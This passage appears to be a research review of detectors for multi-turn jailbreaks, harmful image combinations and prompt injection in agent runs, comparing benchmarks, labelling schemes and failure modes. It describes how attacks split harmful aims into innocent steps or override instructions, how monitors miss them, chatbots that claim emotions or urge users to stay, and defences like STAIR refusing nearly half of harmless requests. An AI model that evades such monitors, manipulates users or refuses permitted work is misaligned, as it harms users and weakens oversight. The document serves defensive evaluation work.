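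A language model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, finds the key step in two passes. It first goes through the finished run, listing errors and noting whether the agent recovered from each. It then rechecks the errors in order, starting with the earliest, until it finds one that the agent never corrected. Recovery requires the agent to change its strategy and make real progress, so repeating a failed repair doesn't count.

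Pan and colleagues compared the model with human annotators on 150 failed runs. The model's key step was within one step of the human choice in 80.0% of them, and the resulting labels for individual steps agreed 89.8% of the time. The second figure is higher partly because of how it is calculated. Two sets of labels differ only between the two chosen key steps, k₁ and k₂, so in a run of T steps their agreement is

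1 − |k₁ − k₂| / T.

A judge that is two steps off in a 20-step run still scores 90%. If key steps were spread evenly over the run, always choosing the middle would score about 75%. When the model labelled another 150 runs three times each, pairs of passes agreed on an average of 90.9% of the step labels.

These imperfect labels still made a large difference. Pan and colleagues trained the same predictors on final outcomes and on key steps. Under a rule that stops a run once its predicted risk passes 0.5, the predictors trained on final outcomes would have stopped 87 to 93% of the runs that went on to succeed, compared with about 28% for those trained on key steps. Part of this gap probably comes from the fixed threshold, because outcome labels mark more steps as failing, which raises all the scores.

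*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) labels harm at the *first hazard step*, the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazardous outcome if the agent carried it out. An action that merely looks sensitive doesn't count. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Creating the link is the first hazard step because only that action exposes the file. For joint harm, this rule places the label on the action that completes the combination.

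One of their four benchmarks, SafetyDrift, already had step labels, which they kept after an audit. For the other three, GPT-5.1 suggested labels, two people reviewed them independently, and the team resolved disagreements. When it was unclear where the hazard began in a run, they kept the run's overall label but left the run out of the timing tests.

| Benchmark | Same step | Within one step | Changed when resolving disagreements |
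|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 88.1% | 95.1% | 4.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 84.9% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 79.6% | 89.6% | 8.9% |

If both reviewers could see the model's suggestion, it may have pulled them towards the same answer, in which case their agreement overstates how clear the boundary is.

To train DreamGuard to warn early, Lin and colleagues also give partial labels to the three steps before the hazard. If the hazard is at step h, each of these steps t gets the label exp(−(h − t − 1)/1.5). The table applies the three kinds of label to a longer version of the file example.

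| Step | Action | Whole-run label | Key-step label | DreamGuard's early-warning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Searches the shared drive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Opens an internal file | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 4 | Moves it to a workspace folder | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 5 | Fixes a typo in another file | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Creates a public link to the internal file | 1 | 1 | 1 |

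The early-warning labels depend only on distance from the hazard. Fixing the typo gets a full label although it has nothing to do with the leak, while opening the file gets only 0.26. If the agent had opened the file two steps earlier, that action's label would have been 0. With enough runs, the model can learn that fixing typos is harmless, because agents also fix typos in safe runs. Safe runs don't correct the low labels on preparation that takes place long before the harm.

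### Hard negatives

If the harmless groups in a dataset are about cooking and the harmful ones about chemicals, a detector only has to recognise the topic. Hard negatives, which are harmless groups that resemble harmful ones, prevent this. Hu and colleagues use harmless conversations structured like attacks, for example with questions that become steadily more complex. They had to generate these because natural harmless conversations rarely look like jailbreaks. Lv and colleagues give an example with images of collectible tickets, cash changing hands and handwritten records. Together the images show an ordinary exchange between hobbyists, but GPT-5.4 mistook it for an illegal deal.

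For combinations, the best hard negatives reuse the items of the harmful groups. Take the agent that can read customer records (A), email an outsider (B), read salaries (C) or post publicly (D). A dataset could contain A with B and C with D as harmful groups, and A with C and B with D as harmless ones. Each action then occurs in one harmful group and one harmless group. Any detector that adds up item scores has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on these four groups, so a detector with a higher AUC must be using the combinations.

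Another option is to search real traffic for hard negatives, which are harmless groups that a detector scores as suspicious. But the groups that look most like harm are the most likely to be undiscovered cases of it. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) examined a method that selects unlabelled examples and assumes they are negative. On most datasets, the selected examples contained more positives than a random selection would have. The larger this excess, the further the method tended to fall behind one that was given the true negatives. Somebody therefore has to review hard negatives from real traffic before a detector trains on them.

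### When a detector learns the source of the data

A detector can also score well by recognising where an example came from. This is a form of *leakage*, in which some feature of the data unrelated to harm reveals the label. Most of Lv and colleagues' unsafe image sets came from image generators, while the team collected the safe sets separately. If the safe sets are mostly ordinary photographs, a detector could score well by recognising generated images. In the synthetic test by Sheta and colleagues, the harmless conversations were the generated ones, so a detector could have used polished machine-written text as a sign of safety.

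Fomin measured how much this matters for single prompts, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. A simple classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a prompt's dataset often determined its label. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a detector based on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912.

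Balancing harmful and harmless examples within a dataset doesn't remove the problem. On one dataset that was half malicious, the detector was 94.5% accurate when it had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% accurate when it hadn't. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data, and none closed the gap.

Hu and colleagues removed duplicates by dropping any test conversation that matched a training conversation completely, shared its first or last two turns, or had the same first or last user message. This removes copies and reused templates, but not conversations that only share a style. UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2 supplied harmless conversations for both training and testing, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector would raise on a new source.

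A team can test for leakage by swapping items between generated harmful groups, such as pairing the pills from one image set with the street scenes from another. The style stays the same, but most of the new groups are harmless. Reviewers should remove any that are harmful by accident. If the detector still flags most of the rest, it is reacting to the individual items or their style, because the harmful combinations are gone.

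## How well do detectors that read whole conversations work?

Hu and colleagues trained their two-level encoder on 98,626 labelled conversations, 48,339 of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. It flagged 92.1% of the 5,856 jailbreaks in the test, missing about 465, and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the 8,182 safe conversations, or about 230.

The model is small, with a 278-million-parameter encoder that reads single turns and a four-layer network that relates the turns to one another. The table compares the model with much larger language models, which apparently worked from instructions alone.

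| Detector | What it reads | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, majority of three verdicts | Whole conversation | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, any of three verdicts | Whole conversation | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Whole conversation | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whole conversation | 66.1% | 4.3% |
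| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole conversation | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Two-level encoder | Last 24 turns | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The short window explains little of Llama's poor result in the first row. That baseline was given only four turns, while the average test conversation has 9.3. But the same Llama model did no better in the second row, where it was given the whole conversation and asked separately about the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak patterns. The encoder's main advantage was probably its training on nearly 100,000 examples labelled by the same rule as the test. Recall also rose from 59% to 78% across the three Claude models, so the gap may be smaller for models released since.

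### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes part of a model to measure what that part contributes. Hu and colleagues tried three reduced versions of their detector:

| Version | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.987 | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares turn summaries, no access to single words | 0.980 | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Access to single words, no comparison of turn summaries | 0.967 | 78.3% | 3.0% |
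| Mean pooling | 0.960 | 75.6% | 4.6% |

The mean-pooling version applies a linear classifier to the average of the turn vectors. This is equivalent to averaging the scores of individual turns, so the classifier can't represent combinations of turns. Its AUC is still 0.96, so most jailbreaks in this test must differ from safe conversations in their individual turns.

Letting the model compare turn summaries raised recall by 15 points at a similar false-positive rate, and also giving it access to single words nearly halved that rate. The number of layers mattered much less. Recall was 90.3% with one layer, 89.8% with three and 92.1% with four, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

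The 15-point drop doesn't show that the model learned combinations of turns, because averaging also dilutes a single revealing turn, which is how Hu and colleagues explain the drop. Their test includes 729 conversations with a single malicious turn inserted into a harmless exchange, and another 318 with a brief attempt to override the assistant's instructions. The full model caught about 966 more attacks than mean pooling did, so these 1,047 conversations could in principle account for the whole gain. Their ablations don't include a version that takes the highest turn score, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

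Hu and colleagues also examined the attention weights in 500 jailbreaks and 500 safe conversations. The model gave later turns more weight in jailbreaks. At turn 21, its attention to single words was about 16 times as high as in safe conversations. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a learned "escalation detector", but a difference in length between the two groups could produce the same pattern, because a model can't attend to turn 21 of a conversation that ends at turn 8.

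### How much of the data is joint harm?

The training labels follow the standard MIL assumption, not the definition of joint harm, because one harmful assistant turn is enough to make a conversation a jailbreak. The attacks in the training set break down as follows:

| Kind of attack | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate-sounding frame, such as research or fiction | 24,392 | 50.5% |
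| Short escalation that exploits earlier compliance | 9,839 | 20.4% |
| Slow escalation from a harmless topic | 4,986 | 10.3% |
| Rephrasing after refusals | 4,657 | 9.6% |
| A task split into innocent-looking questions | 2,095 | 4.3% |
| Instruction overrides and other strategies | 1,214 | 2.5% |
| One malicious turn in a harmless conversation | 903 | 1.9% |
| A final request to turn the earlier discussion into something harmful | 253 | 0.5% |

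Split tasks, which make up about 4% of the attacks, are the clearest case of joint harm. The largest category may also qualify. Hu and colleagues write that each turn in it may look benign in isolation, though they don't report testing this with a judge that sees one turn at a time. Conversations whose only harmful content is in the final assistant turn may qualify as well, because the detector doesn't receive that turn.

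The test set has even fewer split tasks. One source, with 94 conversations, consists of attacks that split a harmful aim over several steps. The detector missed about 465 attacks in total, so it could have missed all 94 and still had the same recall. The paper reports only overall figures, without separate results for each kind of attack or a false-positive rate for the hard negatives. The test includes about 1,250 generated hard negatives, and if all 230 false alarms came from them, their false-positive rate would be over 18%.

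The network has a second output that scores individual turns, designed for an additional MIL loss. Hu and colleagues set the weight of that loss to zero, so the experiment tests a classifier trained on conversation labels alone. It doesn't test whether MIL can find the harmful turn.

*One Turn Too Late* describes a target much closer to joint harm. Its defence looks for the earliest turn at which delivering the assistant's next answer would make the conversation as a whole sufficient for harmful action. It may therefore need to withhold an answer that is harmless on its own, because that answer supplies the last piece of information needed.

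### Tests in which no turn stands out

Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark around their definition of joint harm. The first version contains 1,200 conversations, all with eight user turns, and pairs harmful conversations with harmless ones on the same topic. Equal length matters because a detector could otherwise identify the harmful conversations by counting turns. In CoSafe, an existing collection of 1,800 conversations, every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so length alone separates them perfectly (an AUC of 1).

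On a reworded version of the benchmark, three language models that read the whole conversation had AUCs close to 1: GPT-4o-mini with a judging prompt, and two small safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Either such conversations are easy for language models to classify, or the generated text contains cues that reveal which ones are harmful. The second explanation is plausible because the rewording drew on only 139 templates.

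Mishra and colleagues then tested detectors on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary conversations, all with three user turns. Qwen3Guard's AUC was 0.997, but Llama Guard's fell to 0.695. Their own small model, trained only on generated conversations, reached 0.919. These results are more convincing than those on templates, but the attacks came from CoSafe and the ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, so a detector could still have used differences between the two sources to tell them apart.

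### An assistant that rates the conversation so far

A language model can also judge the conversation before it writes each answer. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this in a fixed order. The model first lists signs of manipulation from a set of 11, such as splitting a task or claiming authority. It then scores an innocent and a malicious reading of the conversation, each from 1 to 10, and finally rates the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

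| Rating | The conversation so far | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Answers fully |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign | Answers fully |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, but the latest question has a harmless answer | Answers in general terms |
| 4 | A disguised request that a helpful answer would have to fulfil with harmful content | Declines |
| 5 | Openly harmful | Declines |

To choose between a 2 and a 3, the model must decide whether the turns together reveal a harmful direction "beyond what any single turn would suggest on its own", which is almost a definition of joint harm. For example, a user might ask about a former partner's gym, then her working hours, then which street near her office is quietest in the evening. Together these questions deserve at least a 3, although each could be innocent on its own.

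The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. Miah and colleagues cut each conversation into prefixes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated every prefix on a five-point scale. Two people independently rated 200 of them. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.90 between the two people and 0.84 to 0.86 between them and Claude. People can therefore apply the scale consistently, at least after training.

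The main test used seven automated attack methods to try to achieve 120 harmful goals that were not in TRACE's training data. The table gives the share of those goals that the attacks achieved, averaged over the methods, and the share of harmless requests that each model answered fully.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the whole conversation | 55.1% | 90.3% |
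| NBF, a filter trained on the course of conversations | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| STAIR, which reasons about safety but trained on single prompts | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Training did not include two of the seven attack methods, and TRACE limited their success rates to 20.0% and 19.2%. The same training reduced the attack success rate on another model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

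Access to the conversation history wasn't enough to make the other defences reliable. Llama Guard read the whole conversation but let more than half the attacks through. NBF held two attack methods to a 7.5% success rate but let another succeed 87.4% of the time. Of these defences, STAIR was the best at stopping attacks, but it did this partly by refusing nearly half of the harmless requests.

TRACE's balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests also depended on its training data and rewards. One variant was trained with a simpler reward and without sensitive but harmless conversations in the second training stage. Two attack methods succeeded against it 0.8% and 3.3% of the time, compared with 20.8% and 21.7% against the full version. But the variant refused 36.7% of the harmless requests in one collection, while the full version refused 7.0%.

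Both collections of harmless requests consist of single prompts, so they don't measure how often TRACE would wrongly restrict a novelist or a nurse who spends ten turns on a sensitive subject. Attack success also doesn't measure recall, because a conversation counts as a failure only if the attacker obtains harmful content. A model can miss the early signs and still pass by declining the last request.

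TRACE noted a sign of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at turn 1 and 85% by turn 7, while the rate in ordinary conversations stayed near zero. Part of this rise may come from TRACE's own refusals, because one of the 11 signs is the user exploiting an earlier refusal. Miah and colleagues report no results for a version of TRACE that saw only the latest message, so the experiment doesn't show how much the earlier messages help.

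### What a model's activations contain

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tested the value of conversation history more directly. They examined the internal activations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three automated attack methods. Crescendo escalates gradually, ActorAttack approaches its goal through related people and things, and X-Teaming plans a strategy before it starts.

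The method looks for a direction in the activations that corresponds to harm. It takes the activations at the end of the user's latest message, averages them over harmful conversations, and subtracts the average over harmless ones. A new conversation scores higher the further its activations lie along this direction. The averages came from conversations about 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals on matched topics, with 20 attempts per goal and up to ten turns per attempt. The test used 50 new goals of each kind.

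For each turn, they gave the model four different inputs:

- the full history, with its division into turns
- only the latest user message
- the original goal after several turns of harmless filler
- the full history joined into one message

Harmful and harmless conversations separated best with the full history. Removing the history generally reduced the AUC, as did joining the same conversation into one message. The separation grew from early to late turns and was strongest in the middle and later layers.

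This suggests that a model's activations combine information from several turns. But the harmful and harmless goals in the test set cover different topics, and the harmless ones include removing rust from a bicycle and finding the entry fee for a national park. A longer history gives more evidence of the topic as well as the intent, so part of the advantage may come from recognizing the topic. The late turns of an attack may also be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge.

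A detector based on one attack method may not catch another. Each direction worked best on the attack method it came from, and transfer was weakest when it involved X-Teaming. The direction for harm also had little in common with a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. A model may therefore represent a conversation as harmful and still comply. These results are correlations, and Husieva and Alvarez didn't test a defence.

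A working monitor based on such signals also needs a reliable threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested similar linear detectors on prompts. A threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and the detectors flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Harm to the user

In the cases so far, the user has been the attacker, but a conversation can also harm the user, for instance by deepening their emotional dependence on a chatbot. This would be harm by accumulation, because hundreds of affectionate replies may be harmful even though a single one usually isn't.

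In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for eight chatbot behaviours that could contribute to such harm. Four are claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or human experiences. The other four are asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presenting itself as better than human company, promising unconditional agreement, and helping to invade somebody's privacy. The detectors judge one response at a time. In the version that worked best, a simple classifier selects suspicious responses and a language model checks them. On responses labelled by a person, this version's precision averaged 0.86 and its recall averaged 0.76.

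Akpinar and colleagues applied this detector to 6,237 assistant turns in 705 conversations from a study of chats that showed signs of delusion. It flagged at least one behaviour in 14.9% of the turns, compared with 1.5% in a random sample of English conversations from WildChat. For each behaviour, they also divided the chance of a flag just after a flagged turn by the overall chance of a flag. This ratio, called *lift*, is 1 if flags occur independently. The flags clustered, with lift ranging from about 3.6 for claims of emotion to 7.3 for asking the user to stay. When one behaviour appeared in a turn, others were 3.6 to 15.3 times as likely to appear in the same turn. They left out privacy violations, which were too rare to measure.

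The clustering shows that flags are concentrated in some conversations, but not that the behaviour builds up. Suppose all conversations are equally long, and the chatbot claims emotions in half of its turns in a tenth of them and never in the rest. The overall rate is then 5%, but the rate after a flagged turn is 50%, so the lift is 10 even if the order of turns within each conversation is random. Shuffling the turns within each conversation and recomputing the lift would show how much of it depends on order.

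Some of the overlap within a turn follows from the definitions, since "I miss you, please come back" is both a claim of emotion and a request to stay. Errors can cluster too, because a detector that misclassifies one reply due to the chatbot's style will probably misclassify the next. In conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, the language-model judge flagged claims of a physical body in 26.7% of responses, and most of the flagged responses contained role-play narration.

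None of this measures harm. Akpinar and colleagues write that the flags "are not evidence of harm to any individual user", and they had no data on what happened to the users. A detector for accumulated psychological harm would need conversations linked to independently assessed outcomes. Without them, a provider can use a count of flags to find conversations that contain a lot of a behaviour, but not to determine at what level the behaviour becomes harmful.

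### Whole conversations against single turns

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) ran the same detector with and without the conversation history. Their method trains a text encoder to give similar vectors to texts with the same label, harmful or harmless. It then gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster centre. The attacks spread their instructions over several turns and replace certain words with substitutes, so a late message may make little sense without the earlier ones. Nearly half of the harmless conversations contain harmful vocabulary.

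The detector scored every user turn, either alone or together with all earlier user turns, and flagged the conversation if any score crossed the threshold. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Input at each turn | Attacks missed, of 568 | Harmless conversations flagged, of 328 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest user turn | 36 | 168 | 77.2% |
| All user turns so far | 24 | 72 | 89.3% |

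Including the conversation history prevented 96 false alarms but only 12 misses. The single-turn version already caught 94% of the attacks, but it also flagged half of the harmless conversations. With the history, the detector could better distinguish a suspicious word from a harmful request. The comparison somewhat favours the version with history, because Qiu and Li chose the threshold on complete requests and used it for both versions. The single-turn version might have raised fewer false alarms with a threshold chosen for single turns.

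Giving a detector more of the conversation doesn't always help. GradSafe, for example, did better on real conversations when it scored single turns than when it read all the user turns together. Llama 3.3 and Llama Guard also did poorly when given whole conversations. The detectors that used conversation history well, such as those of Hu, Miah, Qiu and their colleagues, had all been trained on the kinds of attack that made up most of their tests.

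For ordinary multi-turn jailbreaks, a trained detector with access to the conversation history is probably better than one that judges turns separately, and much of the benefit may come from fewer false alarms. The evidence on joint harm is much weaker. The closest evidence comes from the attacks studied by Qiu and Li, which rely on one kind of disguise, and the equal-length conversations of Mishra and colleagues, which are generated text. None of these studies trained the same model separately on single turns and on whole conversations, then compared the two versions on real conversations in which human reviewers had judged each turn acceptable.

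## How well are harmful combinations of items and agent steps detected?

Images allow a more direct test of joint harm than conversations do, because a reviewer can check each image alone before judging the set. Lv and colleagues used this check to collect 1,434 sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful together. They generated images and also relabelled 640 sets from two existing visual reasoning tests, finding some of those sets unsafe. They added an equal number of safe sets, then used 2,294 sets for training and 574 for testing, with half of the test sets harmful.

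Commercial moderation services take one picture at a time, so the team joined each set into a single picture for them. The other models in the table received the images separately. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Harmful sets flagged, of 287 | Safe sets flagged, of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 47 (16%) | 10 (3%) |
| Tencent moderation service | 86 (30%) | 48 (17%) |
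| Llama Guard 4 | 16 (6%) | 2 (1%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 129 (45%) | 11 (4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 217 (76%) | 18 (6%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 247 (86%) | 54 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 270 (94%) | 47 (16%) |
| MiShield-8B | 264 (92%) | 28 (10%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most harmful sets but passed only 67% of the safe ones. Of the 94 safe sets it didn't pass, it flagged half and apparently gave no usable verdict on the rest. The comparison may also overstate the accuracy of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, because all three had to agree on each automatic label, so none of them could be wrong by those labels.

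Lv and colleagues trained their own detector, MiShield-8B, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B. Before it gives a verdict, it writes three sentences about the important objects, the relations between them, and what they imply together. Training raised the model's recall from 45% to 92% and its false-positive rate from 4% to 10%. Its overall accuracy after training was 91%. Four annotators checked 200 of its test verdicts and agreed with 88% of them.

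It isn't clear that the written analysis helps. Removing parts of it appeared to lower accuracy by 0.3 to 3.1 points, but the paper describes the reduced versions as 4-billion-parameter models and compares them with the 8-billion-parameter model. The complete 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.6%, lower than any of the reduced versions.

A harder test held out whole categories of harm from training. MiShield's accuracy on these categories was 86.7%, compared with 63.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B without this training. MiShield therefore learned more than a list of dangerous scenes. It may still have learned something about how the generators produce harmful sets, because the examples in the held-out categories were generated by the same process.

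MiShield's mistakes show that, as with the chemicals on Amazon, the same objects can seem harmless or harmful depending on how a viewer interprets the images. It misclassified a straw-lined crate and some green cast objects as a hidden landmine. In another set, which included a plastic bag and a kitchen scale, it passed star-shaped tablets as sweets, but they were labelled as drugs.

### Joining the images into one picture

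When Lv and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the joined images instead of separate ones, its recall fell from 76% to 59% and its false alarms rose from 18 to 29. Claude's recall fell from 94% to 64%, Gemini's from 86% to 71% and MiShield's from 92% to 70%. These three also raised fewer false alarms, so they flagged less overall.

One possible reason is that each image gets fewer pixels in a joined picture. A model may also process the result as one busy scene and give less weight to the relations between its parts. The format explains only part of the moderation services' poor results. GPT-5.4 was given the same joined pictures as OpenAI's service and caught more than three times as many harmful sets.

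### Does the detector respond to the combination?

A detector can correctly flag a harmful pair from only one half of it. Suppose somebody sends a chatbot a photograph of an open fire and asks for the warmest place to put their hands. The combination is dangerous because the chatbot might recommend the fire. A detector that flags every question about warming hands would catch this pair without using the photograph.

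A four-cell test can expose this. It includes the harmful pair, each half paired with a harmless partner, and a pair with neither half. The table shows the scores three imaginary detectors would give.

| Image and question | Reacts to the question | Adds up both halves | Reacts to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fire, "Where can I warm my hands?" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Radiator, "Where can I warm my hands?" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
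| Open fire, "What wood is this?" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Radiator, "What colour is this?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row is harmful. If the four cells are equally common, the detector that ignores the image still has an AUC of 0.83, which would look respectable. Its false alarms all fall in the second row, so reporting each cell separately reveals the problem.

The detector that adds up both halves is harder to expose. It ranks the harmful pair above all the others and has a perfect AUC, although it would fail on the agent's four actions, where every action occurs in both a harmful and a harmless pair. The four cells can still identify it through the *interaction*:

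score(both halves) − score(first half only) − score(second half only) + score(neither).

The interaction is 0 for the first two detectors and 1 for the third. A team that wants to know whether its detector has learned a combination should therefore report the interaction, or test the detector on harmless groups built entirely from items that appear in harmful groups.

*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) used a test of this kind on models that read images and text. Standard methods for finding a direction in a model's activations detected harmful pairs with an AUC of up to 0.99. A detector that uses only one half of each pair couldn't score that high on a balanced test, but one that adds up the two halves could. Random directions had an average AUC of 0.68 on one model, so 0.5 is too low a baseline here. Recognising the harm didn't determine whether the model refused to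 answer.

### Known pairs and new ones

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of harmless concepts that become harmful when combined in one generated image. For example, a child and an arcade can together suggest underage gambling. The paper's dataset, TwoHamsters, covers 51 such pairs, with 5,851 prompts that combine two concepts and 11,702 that contain only one.

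Existing filters were tested on images generated with the model FLUX.1. The false-positive rates in the table were calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy.

| Filter | What it reads | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Image | 0% | 0% |
| PerspectiveVision | Image | 25% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Image | 47% | about 1% |
| Q16 | Image | 53% | about 1% |
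| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83% | about 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Prompt and image | 92% | about 35% |

Stable Diffusion's filter checks for explicit content such as nudity, which these images don't contain. NSFW-T seems much better if we ignore its false alarms. It may also have had an easier task because it read the prompts. A language model was told to write prompts that express a particular harm through the two concepts, so the wording may sometimes reveal the intended harm.

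Zhang and colleagues then trained two of the image filters on TwoHamsters. They split the data in two ways: at random, so the same pairs appeared in training and testing, and by pair, so every test pair was new.

| Filter | Recall before training | Known pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21% | 91% | 68% |
| PerspectiveVision | 25% | 85% | 70% |

Recall on new pairs was 15 to 22 points lower than on known ones, but still far higher than before training. The filters therefore learned some features that pairs share and some that are specific to particular pairs. MultiHeaded's precision also fell, from about 68% on known pairs to 50% on new ones, so it missed more harmful pairs and a larger share of its flags were wrong. A random split of the data hides this long-tail problem, because the test then contains no new combinations.

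Detecting harmful combinations becomes more important as image generators improve. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both concepts for only 49% of the paired prompts, so its images were often harmless because it had failed to follow the prompt. FLUX.1 drew both for 99%, and nearly all of those images were unsafe.

### Agent steps joined into one text

For agents, the simplest way to judge a group is to join the steps into one text and give it to an existing safety classifier. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried this on 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that use a computer. Each task divides a harmful aim into steps that look like ordinary work, such as debugging or maintenance. The classifiers read the descriptions of the steps, not the agent's actions.

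| Text given to the classifier | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| First two steps | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| First three steps | 22.0% | 10.3% |
| All steps | 27.0% | 16.2% |

Even with all the steps, Llama Guard, the better classifier, flagged only 27% of the tasks. The Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters all flagged between 15% and 17%, so size made little difference. The test had no harmless tasks, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate, and a classifier that flagged 27% of all tasks at random would have done as well as Llama Guard.

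Joining the text gives the classifier the evidence but doesn't train it to use that evidence. A classifier trained on single items can do well by checking a text for harmful requests or content, and a list of harmless steps contains neither. To detect the agent's leak, the classifier has to connect "read the customer records" with "email this file to an outside address", which its training examples may never have required it to do.

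The rise from one step to three doesn't prove that the classifiers made these connections. If each step independently had a 4.1% chance of being flagged, Llama Guard's recall over three steps would be about 12%, but it was 22%. The model may have combined some of the steps, or the later steps may have been more openly harmful. Scoring the second and third steps alone would help tell these explanations apart.

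Some of the tasks may not involve joint harm. One of the benchmark's ten attack strategies states the harmful aim openly. Feng and colleagues also ran the tasks with real agents and used another language model, which was told the harmful aim, to judge the results. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the agent's model, the judge rated 23 to 34% of the runs harmful after the first step, depending on the agent software, and 45 to 68% by the third. Much of the harm therefore depended on later steps, but a substantial part was already present after the first.

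### Training on sequences of steps

A detector trained on sequences can learn connections that a single-item classifier misses. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a small detector of this kind for *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in content an agent will read. A fixed text encoder turns each step, including the agent's stated reasoning, the tool it used and the result, into a vector. Four extra features record whether the action involves an email address or a website outside the user's known contacts. A transformer with fewer than two million trained parameters then compares the steps. It classifies the whole run and labels each step as harmless, the point where the attack entered, an action that served the attacker, or an attack that the agent resisted.

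On 1,722 test runs with tasks that didn't occur in training, DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks and flagged 14 of 947 other runs. Its F1 score was 0.983. A simpler classifier, which counts outside recipients, suspicious words and similar features, caught 58% of the attacks. The difference was largest when the harmful actions were few or came late:

| What the agent did after reading the planted instructions | Counts and keywords | DriftNet |
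|---|---|---|
| Served the attacker until the end | 90% | 99.8% |
| Served the attacker for one or two steps, then recovered | 11% | 98.6% |
| Served the attacker several steps later | 17% | 93.2% |

DriftNet also flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent read the planted instructions and resisted them. Its flags therefore depend on more than the presence of the instructions, which a good single-item judge could detect. But DriftNet's input includes the agent's stated reasoning, so a sentence about ignoring the instructions might be enough for it to classify these runs correctly.

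A model could also score well on these data by recognizing the fictional world in which a run takes place. All the runs are synthetic, and each world has its own people and companies. Predicting the most common label for each world is 87% accurate, compared with 55% for always predicting the most common label overall. DriftNet's four extra features don't identify the world, but its text encoder processes the names. This shortcut may have raised DriftNet's overall score, but it can't explain how well DriftNet locates the harmful steps within a run.

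Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 12 missed attacks. In 11 of them, the agent's harmful actions were internal operations, such as freezing a card or moving an email, with no outside recipient. In nine, the step labelled as the start of the attack contained no readable instruction, so the labels may be wrong. Detectors could miss joint harm in the same way, because it may involve no suspicious recipient or instruction.

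### Same beginning, different action

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove shortcuts by changing how they generated the training data. They generated a run that became unsafe at a chosen step, then kept everything before that step and wrote two safe endings. In one, the agent refused the risky action, and in the other it noticed the risk and found a safe alternative. A fourth run used the same tools for an ordinary purpose. A detector therefore can't infer the label from the shared beginning or the mere presence of a tool.

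If the beginning stays the same and only the action changes, a detector can't rely on the beginning alone, but it may still be able to judge the action alone. Testing for joint harm therefore also requires the opposite comparison, which keeps the action and changes the beginning. For example, emailing a file should be safe after the agent has opened a public brochure and unsafe after it has opened the customer records. The run with ordinary tool use provides some of this contrast because the same tools appear in a different context, but it doesn't necessarily repeat the same action.

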